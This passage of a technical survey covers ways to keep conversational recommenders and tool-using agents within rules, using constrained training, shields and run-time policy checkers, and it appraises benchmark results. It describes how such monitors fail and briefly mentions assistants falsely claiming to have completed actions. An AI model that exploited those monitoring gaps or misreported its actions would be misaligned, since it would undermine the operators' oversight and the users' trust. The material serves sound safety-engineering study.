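Errors can still occur before or after the engine runs. If the model misreads an answer, the engine applies sound rules to a wrong record. The adviser can catch this by reading the record back ("You need a waterproof camera. Is that right?"), which adds a turn to the conversation.

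The model can also undermine the engine's decision when it words the reply. If the engine chooses a question about zoom, the model might write "Do you want to get close to the fish, or is a fixed lens fine?" A "yes" from the customer would then be ambiguous. Using templates for questions and product facts prevents this and leaves the model to phrase only greetings and small talk. The resulting system resembles the commercial chatbots that Jannach and Chen described in 2022, most of which used AI mainly to recognise intents and names and then answered from templates. The shop still has to write the rules, although a current language model interprets customers' messages far better than those systems did.

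### How much knowledge comes back

Jannach and Chen's objection applies fully to this last design, which restores all the work of a hand-built adviser except the web forms. It applies much less to the others:

| Restriction | What it rules out | What people have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed format | Records that the next program can't read | A list of fields and values |
| Tree of product names | Unlisted products between the markers | Only the current catalogue |
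| Tree of filtered products | Products that breach a recorded requirement | Reliable product data and filter rules |
| Permitted moves | Steps in a forbidden order | Rules on which moves each state allows |
| Checked sentences | Wording that nobody has approved | A sentence for every kind of reply |
| Rule-based engine | Decisions that don't follow from the rules | The whole rule base |

The tree of product names is the clearest exception. The shop already needs a catalogue to take orders, and a program can rebuild the tree whenever the stock changes, so nobody has to model anything new. Limits on price, stock and delivery region take only slightly more work if the shop already keeps those data for its website.

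Filters on other features have greater drawbacks, because shops' product records are often incomplete. If nobody has entered whether the Reef One is waterproof, the program must either hide it, though it might suit the snorkeller, or risk recommending a camera that leaks.

Rules on moves fall in between. Designers need to know which moves are unacceptable in a given state, but can let the learned policy choose the best move. This takes less work than drawing a complete dialogue graph. The rules still need revising when the service changes, and a rule that was sensible at launch may later prevent the policy from discovering a better approach.

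A bank can use its list of funds to stop a conversational adviser from inventing one, and each fund's recorded risk class to exclude those above a client's limit. But the list doesn't show whether a client is about to buy a house. Someone at the bank has to decide that the adviser must ask, and write the rule for which funds to exclude based on the answer.

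## Training a system to respect limits

A rule that forbids a move holds in every dialogue, but someone has to write it. Designers can instead limit how often the system may do something unwelcome and let training find the best policy within that limit.

### A limit and its price

The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost *C*(*s*, *a*) for unwelcome actions and a limit *d* on the expected total cost. Training then looks for the policy *π* that solves

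maximise *J*_R(*π*) subject to *J*_C(*π*) ≤ *d*,

where *J*_R is the expected total reward and *J*_C the expected total cost.

In the camera shop, with a penalty of 4.5 per question, recommending a random camera to a customer who has only said hello is worth −2.25, and asking all three questions first is worth −3.5. Suppose the owner counts each such blind recommendation as 1 and limits the average to 0.1 per customer. The best policy then recommends a random camera to one in ten of these customers and asks the other nine all three questions, for an average of −3.375. It uses the whole allowance because each blind recommendation scores 1.25 points more than asking the questions.

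Learning programs usually turn the limit into a price, the Lagrange multiplier *λ*, and solve

max over *π*, min over *λ* ≥ 0 of *J*_R(*π*) − *λ*(*J*_C(*π*) − *d*).

For any fixed *λ* this is ordinary reward learning with the reward *r* − *λC*. After each round, the program adjusts the price:

*λ* ← max(0, *λ* + *η*(*J*_C − *d*)).

The multiplier rises while the system exceeds its limit and falls while the system stays below it. *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems* (2026) calls the multiplier a "shadow price", the value of one unit of the limit measured in reward. In the camera shop, that value is 1.25.

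The owner no longer has to guess a suitable penalty, but training has trouble settling on one. At a penalty of 1.24 the best policy gives every customer a random camera, and at 1.26 it gives nobody one. Suppose the policy adapts fully after each update and *η* is 0.1. The penalty then rises by 0.09 after a round in which every customer gets a random camera and falls by 0.01 after a round in which none does, so training settles into a cycle of one round of the first kind and nine of the second. Over the cycle, exactly 10% of customers get a random camera, as the owner asked, but the shop launches only the policy from the final round, which gives one either to everyone or to nobody.

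Real training changes the policy gradually, which smooths these jumps but doesn't remove them. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes multipliers that react late and then overshoot, so training alternates between violations and excessive caution. According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), the method converges to the best policy that respects the limit, but only as the amount of data grows to infinity.

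Setting a stricter limit than necessary may not help. *AutoCost* (2023) tried limits below zero. One method, which calculates a permitted change to the policy at every update, reached zero violations but performed much worse. For the multiplier method, a negative limit had the same effect as a limit of zero.

### What the average leaves out

Even a policy that meets its limit exactly meets it only on average. The camera shop's limit doesn't determine which tenth of the customers get a random camera.

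A limit on an average is weaker still if good replies can offset bad ones. *Safe RLHF* (2023) applied the constrained approach to language models, using one learned model to score how helpful a reply is and another to score how harmful it is. Training keeps the average harm score at or below zero, but harmless replies can score well below zero. If a harmless reply scores −10 and a harmful one scores 5, the average is −2.5 and the model meets its limit. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

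In practice, a limit on the average harm score let harmless replies offset harmful ones. A small Llama model trained with such a limit had an average score of −6.9, comfortably within the limit, but 23% of its replies scored above zero, meaning they were harmful. For a second model, every negative score was counted as zero during training to prevent this offsetting, and the share above zero fell to 9%. GPT-4 was stricter and rated 31% of the second model's replies unsafe.

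A cost of either 0 or 1 avoids the problem, because its average is the failure rate. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) used such costs to train a model that plans a car's path. The target was 99% compliance with each of three rules, one of which was to stay within the drivable area. On difficult test scenes, compliance with that rule rose from 78.9% before this training to 92.8% after it in real scenes, and from 75.6% to 83.0% in synthetic ones, still well short of the target. The difficulty of the scenes probably explains some of the shortfall.

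Another, harsher reward fell to zero whenever the model broke any rule. The model trained with it stayed within the drivable area only 80.0% and 75.9% of the time. Under this reward, a plan with one mistake scores no better than a terrible one, which gives the model little to learn from.

A test after training can add a statistical guarantee. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train a model under a deliberately strict limit and then score its replies to *m* prompts kept aside for the purpose. They release the model only if

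average cost + *t* × (standard deviation / √*m*) ≤ the limit,

where *t* depends on the chosen confidence. Otherwise the program returns "No Solution Found". At 95% confidence, a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit has at most about a 5% chance of passing. This guarantee comes from the test on fresh prompts, so a shop could get it for a model trained in any other way. It still covers only the average of a score that another learned model assigns.

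### Whose limits recommenders learn

Recent recommenders mostly use multipliers to protect something other than the user. *MaRCA* (2025) limits the computing resources used for recommendations while maximising revenue. *LWGR* (2026) limits how far a new recommender may fall behind a reference model. A thesis on safe ranking, *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025), leaves recommenders built on language models to future work.

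*SafeCRS* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from what individual users need to avoid. In its example, someone wants a film for an eight-year-old girl in which a woman fights monsters, but has a phobia of firearms and is worried about gore. *Resident Evil* fits the request but not these limits, while *Coraline* fits both.

To measure such failures, they built a benchmark named SafeRec from Reddit requests for film and game recommendations. A language model assigns each film conversation one of 20 sensitivity traits, such as avoiding gore or being distressed by harm to animals. A program then adds a matching sentence to the user's message, such as "I'm squeamish, so nothing too graphic please."

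A risk table determines which films suit which trait. The film site IMDb has a parents' guide that rates sex, violence, profanity, drugs and frightening scenes, which Hao and colleagues convert to scores *s* from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). Each trait *t* has a weight *w* for each subject, and the film's risk is

risk = max(Σ *wᵢsᵢ* / 3Σ *wᵢ*, trigger).

The trigger is a hard veto. It equals 1 if DoesTheDogDie, a site where volunteers list upsetting content, reports something in the film that people with this trait want to avoid, and 0 otherwise. A film breaks the user's constraint if its risk is 0.66 or more.

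For someone who avoids horror, violence has a weight of 0.3 and frightening scenes a weight of 1. A film with mild violence and moderately frightening scenes has a risk of (0.3 × 1 + 1 × 2) / 3.9 = 0.59, so it passes. If it also contains a ghost, a clown or a jump scare, its risk is 1. For people distressed by harm to animals, all five weights are zero, so only the veto applies.

### Two stages of training

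In the first stage, Hao and colleagues took lists of films suggested by GPT-4o, removed the films that broke the user's constraint and trained small models on the result. Each training example has a short passage that names the user's sensitivity and explains which films to leave out, followed by the cleaned list.

The second stage uses rewards. The model writes eight lists for each conversation, and each position on a list receives three scores:

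- 1 if the film matches one that people recommended in the original Reddit conversation, and otherwise 0
- −1/log₂(*k* + 1) if the film at position *k* breaks the constraint, and otherwise 0
- a bonus if the list contains exactly ten films, or a penalty that grows with the difference

Ordinary GRPO would add these scores together before comparing the lists. *GDPO* (2026) explains what this loses. If a model writes two answers, the better one gets the same advantage whether it wins on one reward or on two. Standardising each reward first gives it twice the advantage when it wins on both. SafeCRS therefore uses

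advantage = Σ *wⱼ* (*rⱼ* − meanⱼ) / standard deviationⱼ,

with the sum running over the three rewards.

Standardising matters because matches are rare. If one position in 100 is a match, standardising gives it a value of about 10, so the other two rewards can't easily outweigh it. Violations also count for more as they become rarer. Ignoring the discount for lower positions, each violation has a value of about −1.7 when a quarter of the films break a constraint and about −10 when only 1% do.

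That resembles a rising multiplier, but SafeCRS trains with a fixed penalty. It has no limit *d* and no mechanism that adjusts the weights to meet one. Hao and colleagues report a safety weight of 0.1 in one appendix and a default of 1 in another, so it isn't clear which produced the main results. The choice may not matter much, because raising the weight from 0.5 to 2 lowered violations in the top ten only from 1.1% to 0.6% and hardly affected recall.

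### A large drop in violations

These are the results for films. Recall@10 is the share of the reference films that appear among the model's ten suggestions.

| Model | Top-five suggestions that broke the constraint | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 44.5% | 0.113 |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.1% | 0.138 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 21.8% | 0.068 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after the first stage | 2.2% | 0.106 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after both stages | 1.2% | 0.111 |

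After training, the small model had far fewer violations than GPT-5.2 but found fewer of the reference films. Most of the improvement came from imitating lists already cleaned using the risk table.

A violation rate of 1.2% per film can affect more than 1.2% of users, because each list has five films. Between 1.2% and 6.1% of the lists contained at least one violation, depending on how the violations clustered.

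The comparison gives the trained model an advantage. Hao and colleagues point out that none of the competing systems had a mechanism for respecting personal constraints. Those systems also had no access to the risk table, while the trained model learned from the same table that was later used to mark its answers. GPT-5.2 might recommend a gentle ghost story to someone who avoids horror, and a reasonable person might agree with the choice, but it would be scored as a violation.

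The table also contains errors. In an audit of 50 test conversations, people judged that the remaining reference films met the user's constraint in 74% of cases. With so few conversations, the true share could be from about 60% to 84%. Hao and colleagues describe such conflicts as rare, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of about one in four.

A second audit is more encouraging. People checked 150 cases from two other trained models and found violations in about 0.4% of suggestions, compared with 0.06% and 0.22% for the two models by the table's count. It isn't clear why people objected to so many reference films but so few of the models' suggestions, though the models may tend to choose films well below the threshold.

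Two of the published figures don't fit the violation rates. Hao and colleagues say they treat films without complete records as unsafe. About 8% of the smallest model's suggestions lacked such records, so its violation rate should be at least 8%, not 0.06%. The reported rates apparently leave these films out. A second measure, S-DCG, gives more weight to violations near the top of the list, at most 1 each. The smallest model averaged 0.0055 violations per top-five list, so its S-DCG can't exceed 0.0055, but the published figure is 0.32.

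The average is also a poor measure of how well a model serves people with uncommon sensitivities. The most common trait accounts for 44% of the film conversations, while the phobia of needles accounts for 0.01%, or two or three of the 21,425 conversations. A model could fail all of those users without visibly changing its score.

Results for games need even more care, because a system that fails to name games in the catalogue has little chance to break a constraint. Before training, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, included less than 0.5% of the reference games in its ten suggestions and had a violation rate of 1.9%. After training, it included 18% and its violation rate was 7.7%. The risk table for games is also more lenient. It multiplies each content warning by a weight for the age rating, and the weight for games rated Teen is 0.6. No Teen game can therefore reach the threshold of 0.66,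 even if it carries a warning for blood and the user asked to avoid gore.

### Using the same table as a filter

Training reduced the measured violation rate to 1.2%. Hao and colleagues didn't test the simplest alternative, checking each finished list against the risk table and deleting every film that breaks the constraint. Since the benchmark uses the same table to count violations, this filter would reduce the measured rate to zero for any model, provided the system had recorded the user's trait correctly.

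The filter would probably not lower recall either. The reference films appear to include only films the table allows, so a filter with the same threshold couldn't remove a match. About a third of GPT-5.2's ten suggestions broke a constraint, so it would have to suggest about 15 films on average to leave ten, and the replacements might add matches. GPT-5.2 with a filter would then have no listed violations and a Recall@10 of at least 0.138, compared with 0.111 for the trained Llama model, which still had some violations.

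A filter depends on its data, though, and learning can help when the data are poor. In *Reward Constrained Interactive Recommendation with Natural Language Feedback*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2020) tested a recommender that shows pictures of shoes and learns from comments, such as a request for ankle boots. They ran each of three versions through 100 sessions with simulated users and compared the results. All the shoes were new to the system, so a neural network had to predict features such as heel height from the pictures.

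| Version | Found the right shoe within ten tries | Breached requirements per session |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward learning | 19% | 70.0 |
| The same, with a filter on predicted features | 52% | 16.5 |
| Training with a multiplier and a learned violation detector | 74% | 11.3 |

The filter let through many unsuitable shoes because the predicted features were often wrong. The detector, a network trained to recognise shoes that contradict earlier comments, did better, partly because the detector version needed fewer tries per session. The filter version broke about 1.3 requirements per recommendation, and the detector version broke about 1.0.

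This experiment doesn't show that training works better than filtering. The third version was partly a filter, because it also used its detector while recommending, to reject shoes likely to contradict what the user had said. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the detector and the constrained training separately.

### What training could add

Training may help a recommender respect sensitivities that users don't state. If a parent asks for a film for her daughter's eighth birthday, a good recommender would avoid gore even though she didn't mention it. SafeRec barely tests this, because nearly every conversation contains a templated sentence that states the sensitivity explicitly. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully cover hints that are implicit or spread over several turns. Each conversation also has only one trait, unlike their example of a parent worried about firearms,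 gore and jump scares.

However, the system can recognise a sensitivity in a separate step from choosing the film. As in the design with a rule-based engine, a language model could record the sensitivity for the user to confirm, and the risk table could then remove unsuitable films.

A stronger argument for training is that a trained model can suggest better substitutes. A filter can only delete, so if a model answers the request for a woman fighting monsters with ten violent horror films, the user gets an empty list. A model that has learned the constraint might recommend *Coraline* instead. SafeCRS produced lists with few violations and reasonable recall, but a fair test would compare it with a model that suggests replacements whenever a filter rejects something.

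A trained model might also avoid unsuitable films for which the table has no record. A filter has to either hide all films without a record or let them all through. That choice would have affected 5% to 8% of suggestions from the two trained models whose records Hao and colleagues checked. Nobody has shown that the trained models judge these films correctly.

Designers can use both methods together. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that make clinical decisions, includes a method that blocks inadmissible actions at every step and uses multipliers to discourage other unsafe behaviour. According to the paper, the multipliers give no hard guarantee, so it reports the resulting safety levels. In a film recommender, a filter would have to remove about one in 80 of SafeCRS's top-five suggestions, compared with about one in three of GPT-5.2's, so SafeCRS users would rarely have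 to wait for replacements.

If a program can recognise a violation reliably enough to penalise it during training, it can often block the same violation in use. A bank that penalises its adviser for recommending a fund without asking about planned purchases could instead block the recommendation until the adviser has asked. Training with a 1% limit on violations would still let the adviser skip the question for one client in a hundred.

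Some bad recommendations can be recognised only after the dialogue has ended. If a customer returns a camera because it is too heavy, no filter could have used that fact when the system recommended the camera. The shop can still count the return as a cost in the next round of training, and the system may then recommend lighter cameras to future customers.

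## Checking each reply before it is sent

A run-time check is a test that each draft reply or action must pass before it takes effect. For example, a check can stop a bank's adviser from recommending a fund until it has asked about planned purchases. Unlike decoding restrictions, which act on one token at a time, a run-time check can examine the whole draft, including the free text around a product name.

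The model drafts a reply, and a separate program, the checker, compares the draft with the shop's rules. If the draft passes, the customer sees it. If it fails, the checker reports what was wrong and the model writes a new draft. After a set number of failures, the system sends a safe default, such as a fixed sentence or an offer to fetch a member of staff.

### One draft in the camera shop

Suppose the shop again has only the Reef One, the Reef Zoom and the Summit Zoom, and only the two Reef cameras are waterproof. The snorkeller has asked for a waterproof camera with a zoom. The model drafts this reply: "The Summit Zoom is perfect for snorkelling and works down to forty metres."

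The checker finds the Summit Zoom in the catalogue, so the draft passes the first rule. It fails the second because the dialogue state requires a waterproof camera and the product data list this one as not waterproof. It also fails the third, which allows a technical figure only if it appears in the product's record, because the draft gives a depth and the record does not. The checker sends both faults back to the model. The next draft recommends the Reef Zoom, mentions no depth and passes. If three drafts in a row had failed, the customer would have received a template reply listing the cameras that match her recorded answers.

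Checkers make mistakes too. Suppose a share *f* of drafts break a rule, and the checker misses a share *m* of those and wrongly blocks a share *b* of the good ones. The share of bad drafts among those it lets through is

*fm* / (*fm* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *b*)).

With *f* = 10%, *m* = 5% and *b* = 20%, this is about 0.7%, down from 10%. But the checker stops 27.5% of all drafts, and about two thirds of those were fine. If attempts were independent, about 2% of messages would end with the safe default after three failures. The real figure could be higher, since a model that has made a mistake once may well repeat it.

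### Shields that plan ahead

A checker that considers only the current move may act too late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a checker, called a shield, that also considers what could happen next. In one example, a 100-litre water tank takes in up to two litres a second while its valve is open, and once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve might not close in time to keep the tank from filling up.

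The camera shop could have a similar problem. Suppose the adviser must know all three features before it recommends anything, and must recommend a camera by its fifth message. The shop assumes that a customer will ignore at most one question, which the adviser then has to repeat. A customer says hello, and the learned policy proposes to ask about her favourite colour. This breaks neither rule but leaves only three messages for the three feature questions. If she ignores one of them, the adviser reaches its fifth message with a feature still unknown and has to break one of the rules. The shield therefore blocks the colour question until the adviser has all three answers.

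To build a shield, the designer supplies a formal rule and a model of the environment, which lists everything that can happen after each move. A program treats the dialogue as a game against the customer. It starts with the states that break the rule, then adds every state from which the customer could force the dialogue into one of them, whatever the adviser did. It repeats this until there is nothing left to add. The remaining states form the safe region *K*, and in state *s* the shield allows the moves

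{*a* : every state in *N*(*s*, *a*) belongs to *K*},

where *N*(*s*, *a*) contains the states that the model permits after move *a*.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a system with such a shield never breaks the rule and always has at least one permitted move, however badly the learned policy chooses. This hard guarantee holds as long as the dialogue starts in the safe region and the real environment does only what the model permits. They also prove that the shield forbids a move only if it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model.

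If a customer ignores two questions, the camera shop's guarantee no longer applies. If the shop instead assumes that customers may ignore any number of questions, no shield exists, because no adviser could be sure of meeting the deadline. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) advises lowering the requirements in that situation, if possible. For example, the shop could accept a transfer to a member of staff instead of the recommendation.

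Könighofer and colleagues also point out that a shield can keep a drone out of every state marked as a collision but can't ensure that the drone's vision system recognises an obstacle. A shield for the camera adviser likewise relies on the recorded answers being correct.

Where no move is completely safe, a probabilistic shield allows a move if the chance of a violation within a set number of steps can still be kept within a threshold. Könighofer and colleagues show a weakness in this. Suppose a move carries a 10% risk each time, the threshold is 10% and there are four turns. The shield allows the move on every turn, because the adviser could avoid it on all later turns and so keep the risk at 10%. An adviser that makes the move all four times has a 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% chance of a violation. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a budget that records how much risk the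 system may still take.

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, adapt shielding to language models that act through software tools. They write rules in temporal logic, which describes the order of events. The bank's rule about planned purchases would be

¬recommend **W** asked,

where ¬ means "not" and **W** means "until, or for ever if that never happens". An adviser that never recommends anything also satisfies this rule. MENTOR therefore keeps track of unfinished duties as well, such as making the booking that the user asked for. It stops the model from ending the task while a duty is open and suggests a step that would help.

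### What a checker can see

Suppose the camera adviser can also place orders, and the model proposes to order one Reef Zoom. The order is right if the customer has just said "yes, order it" and wrong if she has said "let me think about it". A checker that is given only the order has to treat both cases the same way.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, calculate what this costs. Let *A* be the proposed action and *p* the probability that it complies with the policy, given everything that has happened so far. A checker that sees only *A* has an extra expected squared error of

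E[Var(*p* | *A*)],

compared with one that also sees the history. If customers have agreed in 80% of the dialogues that lead to this order, the extra error is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and no amount of analysis of the order itself will reduce it. In the airline policy of tau-squared-bench, Kang and colleagues counted 43 requirements and found that 29 depended on the dialogue or on an earlier database lookup.

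NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, which Rebedea and colleagues introduced in 2023, follows dialogue rules that designers script in a language called Colang. A rule might give every question about refunds the same approved answer. Kang and colleagues say the toolkit works with the dialogue but is bound to its scripts, so it can't reason about a policy the scripts don't cover. But designers can combine it with other methods. In the tests for *Soteria* (2026), NeMo Guardrails used a language model to judge each action.

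ToolGuard, the system in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025), turns a policy document into code that checks each action. The code can look up facts in the database but doesn't receive the conversation, so it can't check whether the customer agreed to an order.

A logic solver can handle more complicated combinations of conditions. *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) expresses the airline policy as logical formulas. When the agent proposes an action, a language model extracts the relevant facts from the conversation and the action's arguments. The solver Z3 then checks whether all the formulas can be true together. If they can, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the agent receives the smallest set of conflicting conditions and can revise its plan up to three times before control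 returns to the user.

Without the checker, about half of the changes GPT-4.1 made to the database on the 50 airline tasks were wrong. With it, 29% were wrong, but the agent also made fewer of the correct changes. Some of the remaining wrong changes may have complied with the policy but been the wrong action for the task. The overall success rate rose only slightly.

These are the main differences between the checkers:

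| Checker | What it works from | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted dialogue rules | The dialogue, as far as the scripts cover it | The customer says something that no script covers |
| Generated code | The action and the database | The code approves an order that the customer didn't agree to |
| Logic solver | Facts that a language model has extracted | The model extracts a wrong fact, or the formulas omit a condition |
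| Language-model verifier | The whole dialogue and the written policy | The verifier misjudges what it reads |

### A language model as the checker

PolicyGuard, which Kang and colleagues published in June 2026, is a verifier of the last kind. Before the agent changes anything in the database, a second language model reads the conversation, the policy and a checklist that another model generated from the policy for that type of action. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then approves the action or blocks it with a short message, such as a reminder to offer travel insurance first.

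Kang and colleagues ran the 50 airline tasks four times each, using the same model as agent and verifier. The table gives pass^4, the chance that all four attempts at a task succeed:

| Agent | No checker | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard | Time per task without and with PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% | 32 s, 45 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% | 39 s, 58 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% | 68 s, 112 s |

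Nearly all the improvement came from requests that the agent should refuse. With PolicyGuard, all three agents handled all 24 such tasks correctly in all four attempts. Even if these tasks were a random sample of real requests, the share of tasks with a failure in four attempts could still be as high as about 12%. On tasks that required the agent to change something, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. In both retail and telecoms, only one more task out of 114 passed all four times with PolicyGuard.

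PolicyGuard blocked between 37% and 58% of attempted changes, compared with 71% to 79% for ToolGuard. Many of these blocks were probably right, because the agent had skipped a step it could still complete. Others were plainly wrong. In one Gemini run, the verifier rejected "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" because it wasn't the single word "yes". Gemini completed that task in all four attempts without a checker, but only once with PolicyGuard.

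The verifier also made the opposite mistake, accepting an agent's claim that a gift card would cover a fare difference without checking the balance. The booking system then rejected the payment. In a shop without that second safeguard, the error would have reached the customer.

A typical check took 8 to 19 seconds, depending on the model. When the smaller GPT 5.4-mini checked GPT 5.4's actions, the check took only 2.6 seconds, but pass^4 fell from 58% to 52%. The added cost is small, about one cent per dialogue for GPT 5.4.

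PolicyGuard has a larger gap for a conversational recommender. It checks only actions that change the database, so an agent can promise a refund without being checked, as long as it doesn't issue one. To check recommendations, which are mostly text, a shop would have to send every reply that recommends a product through the verifier, and customers would wait several extra seconds for each.

### A checker in the car

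*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic, 2026) describes AgentGuardUtil, a system from August 2026 that checks an in-car assistant's drafts and leaves most of the decisions to ordinary program code. At the start of a conversation, a language model translates the manufacturer's written policy into rules, some of which a program can execute directly.

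One rule requires the assistant to close any window that is more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the passenger's is fully open, and the rear windows are at 0% and 10%. If the model's draft only turns on the air conditioning, the program works out that two windows have to close and returns the exact commands to add. The program also simulates the draft's own effects, so a draft that opened all the windows halfway and turned on the air conditioning would fail even if every window had been closed before.

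Another 25 checks cover problems such as the assistant claiming to have done something it hasn't. A camera shop could use such a check to reject "I've reserved one for you" when the system has made no reservation. A language model reviews the uncertain findings but can't overrule the definite ones.

The test used 30 hidden tasks from CAR-bench, a benchmark for in-car assistants, with three attempts at each. With Claude Opus 4.8 writing the drafts, 66.7% of single attempts succeeded, compared with 60.0% for the organisers' baseline. The system succeeded on all three attempts for 53.3% of tasks, only one task more than the baseline's 50.0%. It did best on tasks that tested whether it would invent a capability or fact, succeeding in 90% of attempts. It did worst on ambiguous requests, at 50%, because code can check whether the assistant asked a question but not whether it needed to.

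Each turn took 19.2 seconds, up from 3.2, and each attempt used more than four times as many tokens. That is probably too slow for simple requests such as closing a window, which a driver could do sooner by hand.

AgentGuardUtil also has no safe default reply. If the last permitted revision still breaks a definite rule, the model revises it once more and the system releases the result without checking it again. If one of the checks crashes, the system treats that check as having found no problem. This keeps the conversation going, but the system cannot guarantee that replies follow even the definite rules. A bank would need to send a safe default reply in both cases.

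### Turning written policies into rules

Language models can now do much of the rule-writing that made hand-built advisers expensive. Preparing each set of tasks for *Soteria* took a few hours, mostly spent reading the policy and checking the generated output. For *LEANGUARD* (2026), a model drafted rules for retail, airline and telecoms services, and people corrected them. The final set has 45 rules in 583 lines.

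A few hours is less than the workshop days that ADVISOR SUITE's teams spent on a first version, but those teams had to establish what the rules should be, while the benchmarks supply a finished policy. A bank probably has a written suitability policy already, so it could save a lot of work. If none of the camera shop's knowledge is written down, someone still has to collect it from the sales staff.

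*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how often generated rules are faulty. Over five runs, a model proposed 79 rules for the airline and 53 for the shop, many of them duplicates. Automatic checks found that 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the shop rules could not work as written. One rule required the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else, which blocked the lookups the agent needed to identify the customer. After faulty rules were repaired and duplicates removed, ten airline rules and five shop rules remained.

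With these rules in place, the share of database changes that broke the encoded parts of the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. Each check took microseconds and needed no language model. People still had to prepare a set of conditions that the rules could use and a program to test each one.

A rule can run without errors and still misstate the policy it is meant to enforce. In a telecoms test, the policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the generated rule blocked payment requests whenever a bill was overdue, which is when they are appropriate. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying the rules on recorded conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful dialogues.

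Replaying conversations in this way exposes rules that block too much, but a rule that blocks too little never stands out. Winston and colleagues came across one of these. An automatic translation of the airline's cancellation policy contained the formula

booked within 24 hours → may cancel.

For a booking made three days ago, the left side of the formula is false, so the formula doesn't constrain the right side. The solver can set "may cancel" to true, and the cancellation goes through. Human readers of the policy assume that cancellation is forbidden when none of the permitted grounds applies, but the formula also has to state this explicitly. Winston and colleagues tried three automatic methods before settling on a fourth that included manual review and correction.

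Kang and colleagues compared their generated checklist with the airline policy by hand. The checklist covered 34 of the policy's 43 requirements exactly and eight partly, and omitted one. It also contained two items with no basis in the policy and listed three free bags instead of four for some passengers. PolicyGuard's verifier still had access to the original policy, which a system that enforces only the translated rules would not.

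### Where the guarantee now rests

Once a policy has been translated, a program can enforce the translation reliably. *interwhen* (2026) goes further by generating a mathematical proof that the checker's code matches its formal specification. But a language model also wrote the specification, and there is no proof that it matches the policy people wrote.

Anand and colleagues reduce this risk by having one model translate the policy while another invents example cases and labels them as compliant or not. A program compares the translation with the labelled cases, and the models revise their work until the two agree. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't prove that the rules capture every requirement. If both models misread a sentence in the same way, the comparison won't reveal the mistake.

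*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) states that for a translation to be faithful, the written policy and the formal rules must permit and forbid the same actions in every situation the system can reach. Because ordinary language is ambiguous, no program can check this directly, and any automatic judgement about whether the two agree is uncertain.

The remaining risk has a simple limit. If the enforcement code never fails, then for any action

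P(breach of policy) ≤ P(rules permit what the policy forbids) + P(record is wrong).

If the first probability is 0.5% and the system works from a wrong record of the conversation 2% of the time, at most 2.5% of actions breach the policy. The bank has to estimate both figures from samples, so it has a statistical guarantee about the written policy, even though it has a hard guarantee about the translated rules.

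The policy's owners can lower the first figure by reviewing the rules, as *PolicyGuide* (2026) recommends for its generated workflows. Explicit rules make this review possible, and the bank can check them with the same methods it would use for a hand-built adviser's rules. *PolicyLLM* also logs its decisions for regulators. Such a log could help a bank show which rules a recommendation had passed, but not why the model chose that fund.

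Some terms, even "confirmation", have no single correct translation. Yu and colleagues found that without a checker, their airline agent broke the policy in 66.3% of its changes if each change needed its own confirmation, but in 36.8% if one confirmation could cover several changes. A bank can settle this by choosing one reading and writing it down.

"Suitable" is much harder to check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* observes that terms such as "sensitive" and "harmful" depend on context and cannot be fully expressed in formal policy languages. The same applies to suitability, and the bank's rules about planned purchases and risk classes cover only part of it.

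The rule language in *Sapien* (2026) lets a designer write a vague condition in ordinary words and have a language model decide whether it holds. The bank could then forbid any recommendation that is "unsuitable given what the client has said". The program would apply the model's answer every time, but that answer would be a judgement that is sometimes wrong, and the bank would have to measure how often.

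Even narrower conditions can require such a judgement. If a client says "we might move next spring, depending on my mother", a person or a program has to decide whether that counts as a planned house purchase. The adviser could ask another question or pass the client to a human colleague, and the bank can make either the safe default.
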